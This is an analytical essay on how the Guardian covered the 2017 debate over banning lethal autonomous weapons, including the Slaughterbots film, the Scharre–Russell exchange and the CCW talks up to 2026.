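The examples don't quite support Gibbs's claim that lethal autonomous weapons are "already in use". He admits that people dispute whether the SGR-A1 is set up to fire without a human, and most of the other machines were still in development. He expected Taranis to enter service after 2030 as part of the Future Offensive Air System, but the British government had cancelled that programme in 2005, and BAE built only one Taranis, as a demonstrator. Hooton (2015), in *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN*, gave better examples in Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, defensive systems that respond to incoming threats automatically. These are awkward examples for campaigners,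 though, because few people would want to ban a machine that shoots down rockets.

Gibbs also noted that the British government had opposed a ban in 2015. The Foreign Office told the Guardian in April that year that international humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". It added that Britain was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that its forces would always keep their weapons under human oversight and control. The press release did not include this context, which was useful for British readers.

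But Gibbs does not ask how the assurance fits with Taranis, which he describes three paragraphs later. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, had raised this question the year before in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The organisation noted that Taranis had been testing its ability to locate and engage targets, and complained that the government had never explained what would count as human control. The government could deny developing autonomous weapons because it defined them very narrowly, as systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", an ability no machine of the time came near. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*.

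### Ball's case against a ban

The Guardian's opinion pages discussed whether a ban made sense. This was a reasonable question because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked for a ban, although the founders had not. On 22 August, the science writer Philip Ball argued that a ban came too late, that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that the real problem is war and the arms trade.

It is too late to keep automation out of weapons, but not necessarily too late to ban some autonomous weapons. As Scharre pointed out in The Cipher Brief, armies have used munitions that home in on a target by themselves since the Second World War. But states prohibited chemical weapons, landmines and cluster bombs after armies had used them on a large scale. States have occasionally acted earlier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017) gives the example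 of blinding lasers, which a CCW protocol banned in 1995 before any army had acquired them.

The US military had not made up its mind either. In July 2017, General Paul Selva warned lawmakers against unleashing robots "that we don't know how to control" and said he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life, according to Slashdot's *Top US General Warns Against Rogue Killer Robots* (2017).

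Ball's worry about timing is more convincing when applied to enforcement. Scharre thinks whether a ban succeeds depends on how available a weapon is, how dangerous it is and how much armies gain from it. Blinding lasers offered armies fairly little, but autonomous weapons may offer them a lot, and the researchers of 2015 expected these weapons to be cheap and easy to make. They meant this as a reason to act quickly, but it is also a reason to expect cheating on a ban.

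Autonomy is a matter of degree, as Scharre largely agrees. He compares weapons to cars, which acquired cruise control, lane keeping and self-parking one after another, without becoming autonomous at any obvious moment. In 2017 there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Still, laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, as with speed limits and the age of consent. Scharre thinks acceptable forms of autonomy can be separated from unacceptable ones, and Article 36 had proposed meaningful human control over every individual attack as the test. But states will argue for a limit that permits their own weapons, as Britain did with its definition.

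On war and the arms trade, Ball is surely right that ordinary weapons were killing far more people in 2017 than autonomous ones. But this is a weak reason to oppose a ban, since states agreed to ban landmines without first abolishing war or the trade in other arms. It would be a good reason if campaigning against killer robots took attention away from a more promising effort to restrict arms sales, but that claim would need evidence.

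### The editorial's case for stigma

Later in August the Guardian gave its own view in an editorial headed "on the loose". Like Ball, the paper accepted that weapons bans often fail, but it was more hopeful because it thought stigma had worked against landmines and cluster bombs and might work again.

The history mostly supports this. Scharre counts both bans as largely successful, although both have had cheaters. His examples of weapons that armies have avoided without any treaty, such as sawback bayonets and neutron bombs, would also have helped the editorial. But he notes that widespread horror at chemical weapons did not stop Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad from using them.

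The stigma against cluster munitions and landmines has also proved weaker since 2017 where governments feel threatened and think they might need them. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States, which never joined the treaty against them, supplied some to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Most of that treaty's members stayed, so the stigma has not disappeared.

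Autonomous weapons are also harder to recognise than landmines. A drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one with a human pilot, and the army that used it can claim there was a pilot, so it is hard to shame a government for using autonomous weapons.

The Guardian wrongly stated in its editorial that no nuclear power had given up its weapons. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory, though they had never had full control of them. The mistake weakens the editorial's case, because South Africa is an example of a state that disarmed when its circumstances changed.

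### Who stopped the August meeting?

The editorial also suspected that the meeting was cancelled for lack of will. Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador presiding over the CCW that year, announced the cancellation on 30 May, twelve weeks before the talks were due to begin, after several warnings that unpaid dues would lead to it. Schmitt (2017) had reported it in July in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks*. The editorial put the cancellation only days before the talks, which would have looked suspicious. The Guardian also described the GGE as though its aim were a ban, but its mandate was to meet for ten days and submit a report (United Nations, 2017).

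In May, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mainly blamed Brazil for the funding shortfall, even though it had an incentive to blame the opponents of a ban. By the Campaign's account, Brazil owed 86% of the outstanding contributions to four disarmament treaties, including the CCW, and had last paid its CCW dues in 2010. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017) records that Brazil paid later in the year, which allowed the November meeting to go ahead, and that it called for a ban at that meeting. A government trying to sabotage the talks would be unlikely to do either. Brazil had also stopped paying well before states began discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014.

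The suspicion is more plausible if it includes the states that could have found the money elsewhere. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, called the episode a "collective failure", and a later Campaign post, *2017: A lost year for diplomacy*, said the cancellation was "ostensibly" due to a lack of funds. According to the Campaign, Russia had openly opposed setting up the GGE, while Britain, France and the United States supported it but wanted little more from it than shared best practice and greater openness about legal reviews of new weapons. These governments may well have felt little urgency about saving the August meeting, but there is no evidence that any of them arranged for it to fail.

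## How did the Guardian cover Slaughterbots and the Geneva talks?

The states met in Geneva on Monday 13 November 2017, twelve weeks after their cancelled August meeting was due. That day, the Guardian published a report by Ian Sample about a short film.

*Slaughterbots* is a fictional film lasting 7 minutes and 47 seconds. It opens with the head of an arms company on stage, presenting a palm-sized drone as though it were a new phone. The drone recognises faces, carries a few grams of explosive and flies at its target's forehead. The executive boasts that a $25m order would kill half a city, "the bad half". Unidentified attackers then get hold of the drones and use them to kill US senators from one party, and later student activists chosen by what they have shared on social media. At the end Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the founders' letter, appears as himself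 and warns that the technology already exists and there is little time left to act.

Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the film began as his one-page outline, little of which survived. The production company came up with the executive's presentation, and FLI funded the film.

Russell showed the film that Monday at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with an introduction by Toby Walsh. Side events are optional briefings held alongside the formal session, so no government had to respond to the film. The film clearly worked as publicity, and Wareham calls it "central" to the press coverage of that fortnight's meetings.

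### Sample's report

Sample's article, *Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists*, reports Russell's claims that the film only combines technology that already exists and that such weapons would be easier to build than self-driving cars.

The comparison with cars is reasonable for a terrorist's weapon but much less so for an army's. A driverless car has to travel millions of miles without killing anybody, while a terrorist's drone would terrify a city even if it hit the wrong person one time in ten. An army that means to obey the laws of war needs weapons that can tell combatants from civilians, and Walsh thought "stupid AI" could not do that.

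The article also compares autonomous weapons with biological weapons, which most countries agreed to ban in the 1970s. FLI's announcement of the film, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), quotes Max Tegmark making a fuller version of the argument. He says the ban created such a powerful stigma that, despite some cheating, "we have almost no bioterror attacks today". Tegmark probably gives the stigma too much credit. Biological weapons are also hard to make and aim, and they may infect the side that uses them, so most armies and terrorists had little reason to want them. Russell argues that autonomous weapons would have none of these drawbacks. The history of biological weapons shows that a ban can hold even if some cheat, but it is a poor guide to how many would cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons.

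Sample quotes two people, Russell and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, and both wanted a ban. Two days later Sharkey addressed the diplomats as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which ICRAC (2017) describes as a founding member of the Campaign. Both men are experts, and the headline correctly attributes the demand for a ban to scientists. But sceptics were easy to find, since Simonite and Scharre had both published their doubts about a ban in August.

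The article also does not name FLI, so readers who remembered the organisation from the Asilomar principles, or from Sample's own interview with Tegmark, would not have learned that it had paid for the film. Sample may not be much to blame, because FLI's announcement credits the film to "a coalition of AI researchers and advocacy organizations" and never mentions FLI's money. Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists*, which appeared after the week's talks, named FLI as a producer.

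Sample took the British government's position from its 2015 statement opposing a ban, as Gibbs had in August. This was sensible on the first day of the talks, but the British delegation was about to give a newer statement.

### Is the film's premise plausible?

CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017), a notice from Russell's research centre, lists the Guardian's coverage among the film's successes, along with discussions at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The think tank's best-known contribution was a hostile article by Paul Scharre, who worked there, titled *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* and published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. CNAS (2017), the think tank's page on the article, quotes his view that the film's slick production "helps to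 gloss over its leaps of logic" and that the film is "very much science fiction".

Scharre accepted that the technology was real but objected to four assumptions in the film, which Mind Matters (2018), a news site about AI, reprints: governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence works against them, governments cannot keep them from terrorists, and terrorists can launch huge coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, written with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of FLI.

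Scharre saw no evidence that any government planned to mass-produce small drones for killing civilians. The autonomous weapons he had studied were for fighting other armies. Russell and colleagues were more worried about scale, because one person could launch a million drones that need no pilots, whereas a million rifles need a million people to fire them. A stockpile that an army built for ordinary war could therefore become a weapon of mass destruction in the wrong hands.

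The war in Ukraine has since partly settled this. Russia and Ukraine make small attack drones by the million, and Russian operators have hunted civilians with them in the city of Kherson, which UN investigators in 2025 judged to be a crime against humanity. But people still steer most of these drones, whereas the attackers in the film do not need a pilot for each one. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts but not rolled out widely.

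Scharre argued that every weapon has a countermeasure. Armies were already working on ways to shoot down and jam small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Ukraine now hangs nets over roads near the front, and they help, but they don't protect someone crossing an open square. Jamming also becomes less useful as drones become more autonomous, because it mostly works by cutting the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Scharre is more convincing when he says that the film leaves out how people would react. A country that had suffered one such attack would spend a great deal on preventing the next, and the film's characters seem to do little except panic.

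Events soon complicated Scharre's position on terrorists. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, his response to the reply, Scharre (2018) acknowledged that several non-state groups had launched "saturation attacks with drones", meaning attacks by many drones at once, within the past few weeks. That January, thirteen home-made drones had attacked Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it shot down seven and took control of the other six. If so, irregular fighters could coordinate a drone attack, as Russell feared, and a prepared military base could defeat it, as Scharre expected, though a city would have found that much harder.

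Their disagreement about a treaty depends on who makes the drones. Scharre argued that nothing could keep the underlying technology from terrorists, who can buy a hobby drone and adapt it. A treaty binds governments, so it would not stop terrorists. Russell and colleagues replied that a treaty would stop arms companies from mass-producing the weapons. A terrorist with a workshop might make a few dozen drones, enough for a terrible attack but not for massacres on the scale shown in the film.

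Both arguments are sound. Together they suggest that a treaty would do little about the most likely attack but might do a lot about the worst one, provided that the countries with large arms industries joined. In the response that CNAS (2018) quotes, Scharre said that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how it will turn out, and that this has "as much to do with sociology, politics" as with engineering. Russell's two claims in the Guardian in November were about engineering, where Scharre mostly agreed with him.

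### What the states decided

Eighty-six countries took part in the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. Brazil and Iraq called for a ban on the first day and Uganda did so later in the week, raising the number of states in favour from 19 to 22. The United States and Britain said it was "too early" for a prohibition. Israel referred to the "futuristic nature" of the weapons and wanted to proceed slowly. According to Wareham, these three and Russia strongly opposed even discussing a political commitment, let alone a legal one. As a compromise, France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct with no legal force, and the European Union supported the proposal.

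The twenty-two states calling for a ban were far from a majority, yet *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a newsletter that campaigners wrote from inside the talks, reported that most states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. Both can be true, because a binding instrument might restrict autonomous weapons without banning them. The claim of a majority also relies on a statement that Venezuela made for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries. That count is generous, since India, for instance, belongs to the bloc but had not called for a ban.

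In Geneva, DeepMind went further than the August letter its founders had signed. Sean Legassick told the first panel of experts that the company supported a ban because war is too unpredictable to deploy weapons without human control. Two of the invited experts also said inspectors could check compliance much as they do for chemical weapons, if industry cooperated.

The week's result was the group's recommendation to meet for ten more days in 2018, which the CCW's annual meeting approved on 24 November. The agenda was to describe the weapons, examine the relationship between humans and machines in using them, and identify possible responses "without prejudging policy outcomes". The Campaign had wanted at least four weeks of meetings, but few states argued for more than two, mainly because they were worried about the cost. The group was also supposed to meet for ten days in 2017, but the unpaid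 dues cut that to five.

### The report of 17 November

The Guardian covered the end of the meeting with a story from the news agency AFP, *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017). It led with the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, who told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." Gill was responding to complaints about slow progress, and he warned against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue".

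His remark was a poor response to those complaints. The campaigners in the article feared that governments and terrorists would use robots to kill people, not that robots would take over the world. In *Slaughterbots*, too, humans are in charge throughout. By dismissing the fear of superintelligence at a meeting about weapons, Gill confused the two issues, as the Guardian had in its July headline on Musk and Zuckerberg. Digital Trends added to the confusion by presenting Russell as disagreeing with Gill's statement.

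AFP's text could support very different headlines. The science site Phys.org ran the same story under the headline *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). The Guardian's subheading also changed. In one version of the page, it has campaigners warning that an arms race is already under way, and in another it has Gill's plea against drama.

The article is more balanced than its headline. It reports Gill's view that a ban, or even agreed rules, was still a long way off, then gives more space to people who wanted faster action. Walsh said the arms race "is happening today" but was confident that a ban would come, and worried only that people might have to die first. The most useful source is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had not called for a ban but considered limits "urgently needed", a middle position that nobody in Sample's article held.

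The story's main fault is that it doesn't name any of the states that opposed a ban, saying only that the 22 in favour were mostly countries with smaller military budgets and less technical knowledge. It is vague partly because it went online at 5.03pm in London, about an hour before the states adopted their report, so it could only say that they were "likely" to meet again for two weeks. But the opponents had been stating their positions since Monday. A British reader who followed the week through this article and Sample's would have learned of the government's opposition only from a statement two and a half years old, while its diplomats were repeating that opposition in Geneva.

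### The talks in 2026

Nine years later, the states have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down. The CCW's review conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Support for binding rules had become broad, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed to take two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and left open whether it will be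 legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). "Collapsed" is too strong for a conference that ended in an agreement, but it fairly describes the attempt to start negotiating a binding treaty, and any one of the convention's 128 parties can still block the next attempt.
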